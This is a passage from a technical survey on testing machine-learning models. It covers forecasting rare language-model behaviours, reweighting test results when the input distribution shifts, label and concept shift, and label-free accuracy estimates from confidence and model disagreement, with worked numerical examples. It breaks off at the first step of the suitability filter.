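Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct the input distribution themselves in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw random vectors from a normal distribution and turn each one into a prompt by choosing the nearest tokens in a second model's vocabulary. They then use splitting to estimate how often the tested model gives extremely long or repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to the tested model's internals and worked on 12 models, including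 GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of the second model. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment, since users do not write prompts this way.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Importance sampling and splitting cause many failures during the test, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. A third approach extrapolates from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each query has its own probability of producing a given behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and the paper extrapolates this rise from the test to deployment.

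They convert each query's probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The forecast assumes that, for the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

This is the forecast of the highest score among n queries. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than the line implies, and it may be too high if the scores have an upper limit.

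Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. The line through these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of queries | Score ψ | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using the probability of specific outputs that contain dangerous information. The next table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

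| Queries in the test | 10,000 queries in deployment | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method did better where the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment that counted how often the model's sampled answers contained the information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

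Part of the error comes from chance in the choice of test queries, because the line is fitted to only ten points. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold. The average error was 0.80 orders of magnitude for forecasts from a single test set, which is all developers usually have, and 0.38 when they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets.

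Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from their own estimates. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to estimate the distribution of probabilities, and predicted the worst case in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and most of the original requests, with 25 versions each, would have had versions in both sets.

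*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the Gumbel forecast on 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked toxic. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. This is a severe test, since the ten highest scores are almost a quarter of such a small set and may lie well outside the tail. With 5,000 test prompts and other scores, such as response length or a toxicity rating, the forecasts were more often too high. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer cannot correct them with a fixed safety margin.

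Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line must stay straight up to the deployment size, and the test must contain the kinds of query that will score highest in use. The second condition can fail with snowy road signs. A test of 1,000 signs may well contain none, in which case the line would describe only daylight and night rain. A deployment with 100,000 signs would include about 100 snowy ones, whose failure probabilities are unrelated to that line.

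If scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better formula cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In an artificial task where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts made the models reply to ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept normal replies and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

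Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to later work. Even a small change could matter greatly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, while their highest scores differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

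## Recalculating the failure probability when the inputs change

The failure probability p depends on the operational profile, so it can rise without any change to the model. Suppose the car with the road-sign classifier moves to a snowier region. Temporary signs partly covered by snow now make up 2% of demands instead of 0.1%, and signs in daylight make up 93.1% instead of 95%. The classifier's probability of failure on each type of sign stays the same.

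| Type of input | Old share | New share | Failure probability within the type | Old contribution to p | New contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in daylight | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00093 |
| Signs in night rain | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.00049 | 0.00049 |
| Temporary signs partly covered by snow | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.00040 | 0.00800 |
| All signs | 1 | 1 | | 0.00184 | 0.00942 |

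The failure probability is now 0.0094, five times the old value, or about one failure in every 106 signs. A confidence bound from tests on the old mix is still valid for that mix, but it may be far too low for the new one.

### Reweighting old test results

A tester who knows the new profile can often recalculate p from the old tests. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x under the old profile and Q′(x) its probability under the new one. If the model fails on the same inputs as before, the new failure probability is

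p′ = Σ Q′(x) F(x) = Σ Q(x) [Q′(x) / Q(x)] F(x)

The right side is an average over the old profile in which each failure has the weight w(x) = Q′(x)/Q(x). The estimate from n random tests under the old profile is therefore

p̂′ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

Importance sampling uses the same formula, but lets the tester choose a test distribution that makes failures common. Recalculation reuses existing tests, whose distribution may be poorly suited to the new profile. In the road-sign example, the weights are 0.98 for daylight, 1 for night rain and 20 for snow.

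The calculation is valid under three conditions.

- The right answer for each input has not changed.
- Every kind of input in the new profile could also have occurred in the old test. For a new sign design, Q(x) is zero and the weight does not exist.
- If the tester assigns weights by type, the inputs within each type must be the same as before. If the new region has heavier snow and the classifier fails on 60% of snowy signs, p is 0.0134, but the reweighted tests will still point to 0.0094.

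Even then, the estimate may be too imprecise to use. If the tester took 3,000 signs in proportion to the old profile, only three were snowy. Each failure on a snowy sign adds 0.0067 to the new estimate, whose standard error is about 0.006. There is a 22% chance that the classifier read all three correctly, in which case the estimate is about 0.0014, lower than p was before the snow.

The estimate is only as precise as one from about 290 random tests under the new profile. The effective number of tests, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is much higher, at about 2,200, because it ignores where failures are expected, and most of them are expected on the few inputs with a weight of 20. The best remedy is to label more snowy signs. About 180 of them would bring the standard error down to 0.001.

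### Describing the new profile

Calculating the weights requires the new shares of demands. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the effect of these shares with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so either tester could have reweighted their results to get 90.7%, the accuracy expected on random German photographs.

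An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work. Wiesbrock proposes dividing this domain into classes by features such as weather, track curvature and signals, and giving each class a probability. Nobody could write down a probability for every combination of features, so engineers state how common each value is on its own and add simple rules for how features depend on one another, such as that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

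With such a model, a tester can sort existing tests into the classes and reweight them. Every class with a non-negligible probability must contain tests, and the tester must recalculate the statistical significance of the results. The classes should also be fine enough that the failure probability is roughly constant within each. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically. He develops the model for automatic trains and cites earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities worked better than testing combinations of features evenly. An explicit model also lets a customer see and dispute the assumed shares, which is useful because p is sensitive to them. For example, if snowy signs make up 4% of demands instead of 2%, p is 0.0174.

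A tester who can't sort inputs into types can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. The tester trains a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives input x a probability g(x) of being new, the weight is g(x)/(1 − g(x)). Large weights are very sensitive to errors in g. A snowy sign should get a g of 0.952, which gives the weight of 20. If the second classifier outputs 0.90 instead, the weight is 9, and the estimate of p falls from 0.0094 to 0.0050.

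### Label shift and concept shift

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the failure probability within each class does not change and the tester needs only the new class proportions. The tester can often estimate these from the classifier's predictions, without new labels.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. In the test, 10% of patients had pneumonia, so the failure probability was 0.055. In winter, the classifier flags 22% of patients. If π is the new share of pneumonia cases, then

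0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22

This gives π = 0.2 and a new failure probability of 0.06. With more classes, the tester solves one such equation for each class, which works only if the classes produce clearly different patterns of answers.

The result is wrong if the images themselves have changed. Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia stays at 10%, but a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The classifier now flags 18% of patients. A tester who assumes label shift concludes that 15% have pneumonia and that the failure probability is 0.058, when the actual value is 0.10.

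The extra snow in the road-sign example is not a label shift either. If every class of sign is as common as before, all the class weights are 1, and weighting by class gives the old failure probability of 0.00184.

Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift, such as a new speed limit at town-entry signs. If these signs make up 1% of demands and the classifier still gives the old limit, p rises to about 0.012. The images are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the recalculated p stays at 0.00184. A tester who knows about the new law can relabel the old images and count the failures again. Otherwise, testers can detect the change only by collecting new labels.

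### A bound for a different profile

If the old test had no failures, reweighting gives an estimate of zero for every new profile, so the tester needs a bound. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives one for nuclear protection systems. These systems respond to several kinds of incident, which may occur at different frequencies in operation than in the tests.

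Let nᵢ be the number of tests of type i, qᵢ the unknown failure probability within that type, and sᵢ its share of demands under the new profile. The probability that no test fails is

Π (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ

The method considers every combination of qᵢ for which this probability is at least α, and finds the one with the highest total Σ sᵢqᵢ. When the qᵢ are small, the condition is approximately

Σ nᵢ qᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

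At 95% confidence, the right side is about 3. Raising qᵢ uses up this allowance at a rate of nᵢ and increases the total at a rate of sᵢ. The total is therefore highest when the whole allowance goes to the type with the largest ratio of sᵢ to nᵢ, which gives the bound

ln(1/α) × max(sᵢ / nᵢ)

Suppose a road-sign classifier passes 3,000 tests without a failure: 2,850 in daylight, 147 in night rain and 3 in snow. Under the old profile, each condition's share of inputs divided by its number of tests is 1/3,000, and the bound is the usual 0.0010. Under the new profile, snow makes up 2% of inputs, so its ratio is 0.02/3, about twenty times the others, and the bound is 0.020.

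The approximation is too pessimistic for a type with only three tests. Three successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 0.63. Multiplying this by the type's 2% share of demands gives a bound of 0.0126. Bishop and Povyakalo show that a bound calculated from one type in this way can be slightly too low when several types have similar ratios. In the road-sign example no other type has a similar ratio, so 0.0126 is exact. This is more than twelve times the old bound because the calculation assigns all the remaining uncertainty to the type whose share grew most and which had the fewest tests. A type with no tests would add its whole share of demands to the bound.

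Running extra tests of the rare types in advance can keep the bound from rising when their share grows. To allow for an increase of Δ in a type's share, the tester adds NΔ tests of that type, where N is the original number of tests. For the snowy signs this is 3,000 × 0.019, or 57 tests. If all of them succeed, the bound under the new profile is again 0.0010. The classifier in the example would almost certainly fail at least one of the 57, since it misreads 40% of snowy signs.

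Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests divided into five classes. The rarest class has six tests and makes up 0.2% of demands. If its share rises to 10.2%, the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.0010 to 0.040. Adding 300 tests of this class protects against that change, but if another class grows by ten percentage points instead, the bound could be as high as 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps the bound at 0.0010 whichever class grows by that amount.

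An earlier method, from *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), describes the profile by how often each part of a program runs. In one example, a branch of the program ran 1% of the time in testing and 50% of the time in operation, which raised the bound 17-fold. Most neural networks carry out the same calculations for every input, so the version based on types of input suits them and this one does not.

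*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) estimates the failure probability, instead of bounding it, when self-driving cars move to a new city. The cars report how often they meet each class of situation, and the manufacturer updates the profile. After tᵢ tests of class i without a failure, the estimated failure probability for that class is 1/(2 + tᵢ), the posterior mean under a uniform prior. If the sum of these estimates, weighted by the updated profile, exceeds a limit, the manufacturer runs more tests.

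For the 3,000 failure-free road-sign tests, this estimate is 0.00086 on the old mix and 0.0047 on the new one. An extra failure-free test in class i reduces the estimate by about sᵢ/(2 + tᵢ)², so roughly the first 90 extra tests should all be of snowy signs. But the estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the inputs, because a class without tests counts as failing half the time. On the old mix, treating all signs as one class would give 0.00033.

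### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Reweighting also assumes that the tester knows the right answers for a random selection of the old inputs. Often the tester has answers only for inputs that an earlier decision selected. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay loans only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns a patient's blood value only if a doctor orders the test.

Suppose a fleet labels road signs by looking them up on a map. It can label half of the signs in daylight and night rain this way, but only a tenth of the snowy ones, because temporary signs are rarely on the map. The failure rate among labelled signs is then 0.0015 on the old mix. A tester who gives snowy signs a weight of 20 but ignores the missing labels estimates the failure probability p on the new mix at about 0.003 instead of 0.0094.

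Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. Let D be 1 if an old input has a label and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability that input x receives one. For failures, their formula is

p′ = average over the old profile of [Q′(x) / Q(x)] × [D / π(x)] × F(x)

A labelled snowy sign now has a weight of 20/0.1, or 200, while a labelled daylight sign has a weight of about 2.

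Besides the conditions for ordinary reweighting, the formula requires that every kind of input has some chance of being labelled, and that this chance depends only on features the tester has recorded. If doctors order a test because a patient looks ill, and nobody records how the patient looks, the estimate will be biased. The data alone can't show whether unrecorded features affect which inputs get labelled, or whether the right answer for a given input has stayed the same.

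Weights as large as 200 make the estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston add a model that predicts the loss on each input. They average its predictions over unlabelled inputs from the new setting, then use the weighted labelled results only to correct the model's errors. Prediction-powered active testing uses a similar correction. Small errors in the weights and in the loss model affect the result mainly through their product, so a 10% error in each leaves an error of roughly 1% in the result.

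They tested the method on records from American intensive care units, with a model trained at one hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. When they simulated outcomes, and so knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three target hospitals, but its total error was not always lower. Correcting only for the change in patients worked about as well at one hospital, as did correcting only for the missing labels at another. The results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

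They then used real outcomes for four conditions that doctors diagnose with laboratory tests. For two of these, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was much lower than their corrected estimate at one or two of the hospitals. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because untested patients have no recorded outcome.

### Changes in the data pipeline

Inputs can change because the world has changed or because a fault has altered how the system records the world. If a fault in a car's camera darkens pictures taken in daylight, a tester who looks only at the images may conclude that the car now drives more at night.

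Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that reweighting can make performance estimates worse in such cases. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, based partly on their recent listening. In one scenario users actually listened less, while in another a database fault set the recorded listening to zero for half of them. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

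| Cause of the shift | Error without any correction | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting failed after the fault because it gave more weight to users in the old data who had no listening. Many of those users really were about to leave, but most of the users whose listening was wrongly recorded as zero were still active.

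The alternative is to reproduce the fault on the old data, for which the right answers are known. Leest and colleagues set the same share of old records to zero, or repeat whatever else went wrong, and run the model on the altered records. They also reweight these records, using only features the fault did not affect. In the camera example, the tester would darken labelled daylight images and count the new failures.

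When faults caused missing data, the error in the estimated accuracy of the subscriber model averaged 13.5 percentage points without correction, 4.9 with reweighting alone and 3.0 with the combined method. Across twelve public datasets, the corresponding errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7. However, for the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults, making no correction gave a smaller error than the combined method.

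These tests favoured the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and gave the method details of them. In a twelve-week illustration with several faults, the method did not detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop would have happened even without the faults, and the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled that week. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. A change in subscribers' behaviour that the recorded features do not reflect would produce such a drop, and neither reweighting nor reproducing faults could detect that change.

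They also cap the weights at 5 to keep the estimates stable. In the road-sign example, this cap would reduce the recalculated p from 0.0094 to 0.0034.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data, using the relationship between the two in other models. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. When they plotted different models' accuracy on the new sets against their accuracy on the old ones, the points lay almost on a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, named this pattern and reported it for variants of both collections, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about the position of objects.

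The line appears when both accuracies are on a probit scale, which converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one model scores 90% on the old data and 80% on the new, and another scores 95% and 88%. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these scores gives two points, and the line through them predicts that a model that scores 98% on the old data will score about 94% on the new.

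The prediction becomes less useful when failures are rare. For a model with the road-sign classifier's old failure probability of 0.00184, the same line predicts a new one of 0.0099. If the model lies 0.2 above or below the line on the probit scale, the true value is 0.0057 or 0.017, which differs from the prediction by a factor of about 1.7.

The relation also does not have to hold in general. Suppose a second road-sign network fails on 0.05% of daylight signs, 1% of signs in night rain and 70% of snowy signs. Its failure probability is 0.0017 on the old mix, slightly lower than the first network's 0.0018. On the new mix it is 0.0150, much higher than the first network's 0.0094.

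Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied such changes in mix with 500 models on each of six image datasets. About 90% of the training images came from a majority group and the rest from a minority group, while the new test set had equal numbers of both. Accuracy on the new data followed a curve instead of a line. The curve bent more when the training data contained a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In part of the range, models with higher accuracy on the majority group had consistently lower accuracy on the minority group. Liang and colleagues also found that methods that predict accuracy on new data from the agreement between models overestimated it when such correlations were present.

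The relation can reverse if the training labels contain errors. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading cue. They corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the old distribution went with lower accuracy on the new one. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit the wrong labels exactly. In a simulation with a simple linear model and some wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old distribution and lowered it on the new one.

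The trend can also reverse in part of a test set even when the whole set gives a straight line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched seven test sets for large groups of inputs on which models with higher old accuracy did worse. For each test set, the table gives the largest group with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

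| Test set | Inputs in the full set | Share in the largest such group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the group. The signs can differ because accuracy on the full set averages gains on some images with losses on others. If a better model gains ten percentage points on a quarter of the images and loses two on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by one point.

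The search selected these groups for their negative correlation, so some of the effect could be chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the correlation on models that the search had not used, but they did not test the groups on new images. The groups are also hard to describe. One kind of finding around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected chest X-rays and 61% of all of them, a difference too small for a hospital to identify which patients are at risk.

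*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers an explanation for why the line is so common in published results. It derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines do not meet them. A tester who wants to use the line therefore needs evidence that the cues in the old data still hold in the new setting, which usually requires labeling some new inputs.

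## Checking a deployed model with few labels or none

The operator of a deployed model usually has many inputs but few labels. If the operator cannot reweight old test results, they can estimate accuracy from the model's outputs on the new inputs, or label some inputs as they arrive and track the failure rate.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

In the earlier example of concept shift, a new speed limit at town-entry signs raises the classifier's failure probability p from 0.0018 to about 0.012, but the images and the classifier's answers stay the same. A method that uses only images and answers must give the same estimate before and after the change, so its estimate is wrong by at least half the increase in p, about 0.005, either before or after.

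By the same argument, if two situations produce identical unlabelled data but have failure probabilities p_A and p_B, every label-free estimate is off by at least |p_A − p_B|/2 in one of them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* against expecting a guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift.

Even if concept shift is ruled out, the problem remains. Suppose 3% of signs now have a design that was not in the old test set, and the classifier reads all of them as "no parking". These signs add nothing to p if that is what they mean, and 0.03 if it isn't. The new images and old labels are not enough to determine which is true. Every label-free estimate therefore needs an assumption that connects the old labels to the new inputs.

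### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier gives each class a score z, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise for every other value. Its average confidence on new inputs is then a good estimate of its accuracy on them. But most neural networks are overconfident, so testers first correct the confidence using labelled inputs from the old distribution, commonly in one of three ways.

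- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, so that the confidence becomes the largest value of e^(z_j/T) / Σ e^(z_k/T). A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Li and colleagues choose the T that makes average confidence equal accuracy on the old inputs.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) measures how far average confidence exceeded accuracy on the old inputs and subtracts the same amount on the new ones. If the old figures were 97% and 95%, and average confidence is now 92%, the estimated accuracy is 90%.
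- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) looks for a threshold such that the share of old inputs above it equals the old accuracy. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the estimate.

All three assume that confidence relates to correctness the same way on new inputs as on old ones. In the road-sign example, the ATC threshold could fit the old mix exactly even though the classifier is often confident when it misreads snowy signs.

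| Type of input | Failure probability | Share below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in daylight | 0.001 | 0.00125 |
| Signs in night rain | 0.01 | 0.0112 |
| Temporary signs partly covered by snow | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All signs, old mix | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| All signs, 2% snowy | 0.0094 | 0.0037 |

The errors within the three types cancel on the old mix, so a check on old data would not reveal a problem. When snow becomes more common, the errors no longer cancel, and ATC misses more than half of the failures.

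Li and colleagues address a similar cancellation between classes. When some classes are rare in the training data, a network tends to be overconfident in the common classes and underconfident in the rare ones, and a single temperature corrects neither error. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each predicted class. Across three image-classification tasks with 197 shifts, this reduced the average error of the estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points. An ensemble that averages several corrected scores had an error of 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method. Errors were much larger for the F1 score, at 14.8 and 20.6 points.

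The ensemble's members differ from task to task, and an operator with a new task would have to choose them without knowing the true accuracy. Separate parameters help only partly when class frequencies change. In one test with only the two rarest of ten classes, they reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a new hospital scanner. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and patient population have not changed, and to label a small sample if the shift may be severe.

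### Confidence on unseen subtypes

The assumption about confidence fails badly when a model meets new subtypes of a familiar class. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize broad classes, such as "dog" or "fungus", using only some subtypes of each class, then tested them on the remaining subtypes. On CIFAR-100 and two collections derived from ImageNet, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, while average confidence fell by only 7 to 16 points. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs covering thousands of species, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and average confidence by 2 to 4.

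ResNet-50's accuracy on 25 broad ImageNet classes dropped from 91.0% to 60.7%, and its confidence dropped from 93.4% to 82.3%. DoC would subtract the original 2.4-point gap between confidence and accuracy from the new confidence and estimate the new accuracy at 79.9%, which is 19 points too high.

Su and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to images of the familiar subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the new subtypes. Its average confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images but by 9.9 points on the new subtypes. An estimator that works on blurred road signs may therefore fail on clean photographs of redesigned ones.

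Two standard remedies, temperature scaling and detecting unusual inputs, helped only a little. Temperature scaling on the familiar ImageNet subtypes almost eliminated the calibration error there, but only reduced it from 21.7 to 17.8 points on the new subtypes. A detector based on low confidence, with a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, caught only 12 to 16% of images from new subtypes in the ImageNet collections.

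When Su and colleagues trained on more varied data, with four subtypes per class instead of one but the same number of images per class, the gap in calibration error between familiar and new subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points. Their main experiments used networks trained from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the gap on the 25 broad classes from 19.2 to 12.8 points, so the gap may generally be smaller for such networks.

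### Agreement between models

A second model can also provide evidence of failures. If two models classify the same image differently, and only one answer can be right, at least one of them has failed. The share of inputs on which they disagree therefore can't exceed the sum of their failure probabilities. For example, if two road-sign networks disagree on 2% of signs, their average failure probability is at least 1%. This bound holds under any distribution shift, but the true average may be higher because the models may also make the same mistake.

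One method of estimating accuracy from agreement fits a line to the agreement rates of many pairs of models on old and new inputs, which takes no labels. It must also assume that accuracy follows the same line. Misleading cues can break this assumption, as they can with accuracy on the line.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) turned disagreement into an upper bound on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The bound starts from a simple identity. A classifier's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the truth, so

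new error = old error + (disagreement with the truth on new inputs − disagreement with the truth on old inputs)

Nobody knows the truth on the new inputs, so the method puts the critic in its place. If the critic's difference in disagreement is at least as large as the truth's, the right side becomes an upper bound. The tester must also add a term for sampling error,

√[ (n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new) ]

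where n_old and n_new are the numbers of inputs and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails.

The bound assumes that the classifier does no worse against the true labels than against the critic. Whether this holds depends on which functions the critic can compute. A critic that could compute any function would disagree with the classifier on every new input the old data did not cover, making the bound useless. In practice the critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or logits, so the bound can fail if the true labels differ from the classifier's answers in a way that no such function can match.

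Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that old and new inputs often overlap. On images that could come from either set, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the classifier, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Mishra and Liu train another network to tell new inputs from old ones, and use it to give less weight to disagreement on inputs that look old. This adds the assumption that, where the two sets overlap, the classifier fails no more often on new inputs than on old ones.

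The comparison used ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The table covers networks trained in the ordinary way, with critics that use the logits.

| Method | Average error of the estimated accuracy | Share of estimates that did not exceed the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| DoC | 10.5 points | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's bound | 15.3 points | 99% |
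| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |

ATC was the most accurate of these methods, but it overestimated accuracy 71% of the time. ODD's bound was closer to the true value than the original bound, but less reliable. Mishra and Liu set δ to 0.01, so the bound should have failed about 1% of the time, but ODD's failed 7% of the time. For networks trained to produce similar features for old and new inputs, both bounds failed about a quarter of the time.

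None of these bounds can show that the failure probability is very low. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new inputs and δ = 0.01, the sampling term alone is 0.034. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 11.5 million of each, and all the old inputs would need labels.

### Results on many kinds of shift

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across models. A value of 1 means the estimator ranks the models correctly, and a negative value means it tends to rank worse models higher. The table gives results for the four estimators that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. COTT measures how far the model's predicted mix of classes is from the true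 mix in the old data.

| Dataset | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
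| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Nine of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the kind of shift most earlier studies used. On each of the last three datasets, at most one did. These datasets consist of groups for which the training data contained a misleading correlation. For example, most blond people in the face dataset are women, so a network may classify a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence.

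Yu and colleagues conclude that such correlations play a key role in the failures. As a check, they repeated the analysis on single classes of another dataset, which also form subgroups but have no strong misleading correlation. The five estimators they tested there worked reasonably well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

COTT probably failed for a different reason. Each of the last three test sets contains only one class, so a perfect model would predict that class every time. COTT compares the predictions with the old mix of classes, where that class was much less common, so it gives the best models the lowest scores. Yu and colleagues left COTT out of their check on single classes.

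Even if estimated and true accuracy had a correlation of 1, the estimates could be too inaccurate for deciding whether to deploy a model. An estimator that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models correctly, so it could help an operator choose between them.

### The suitability filter

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test of this for users who want to apply an existing classifier to their own unlabelled data.

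1. The classifier's developer sets aside a labelled sample that played no part in training or testing.
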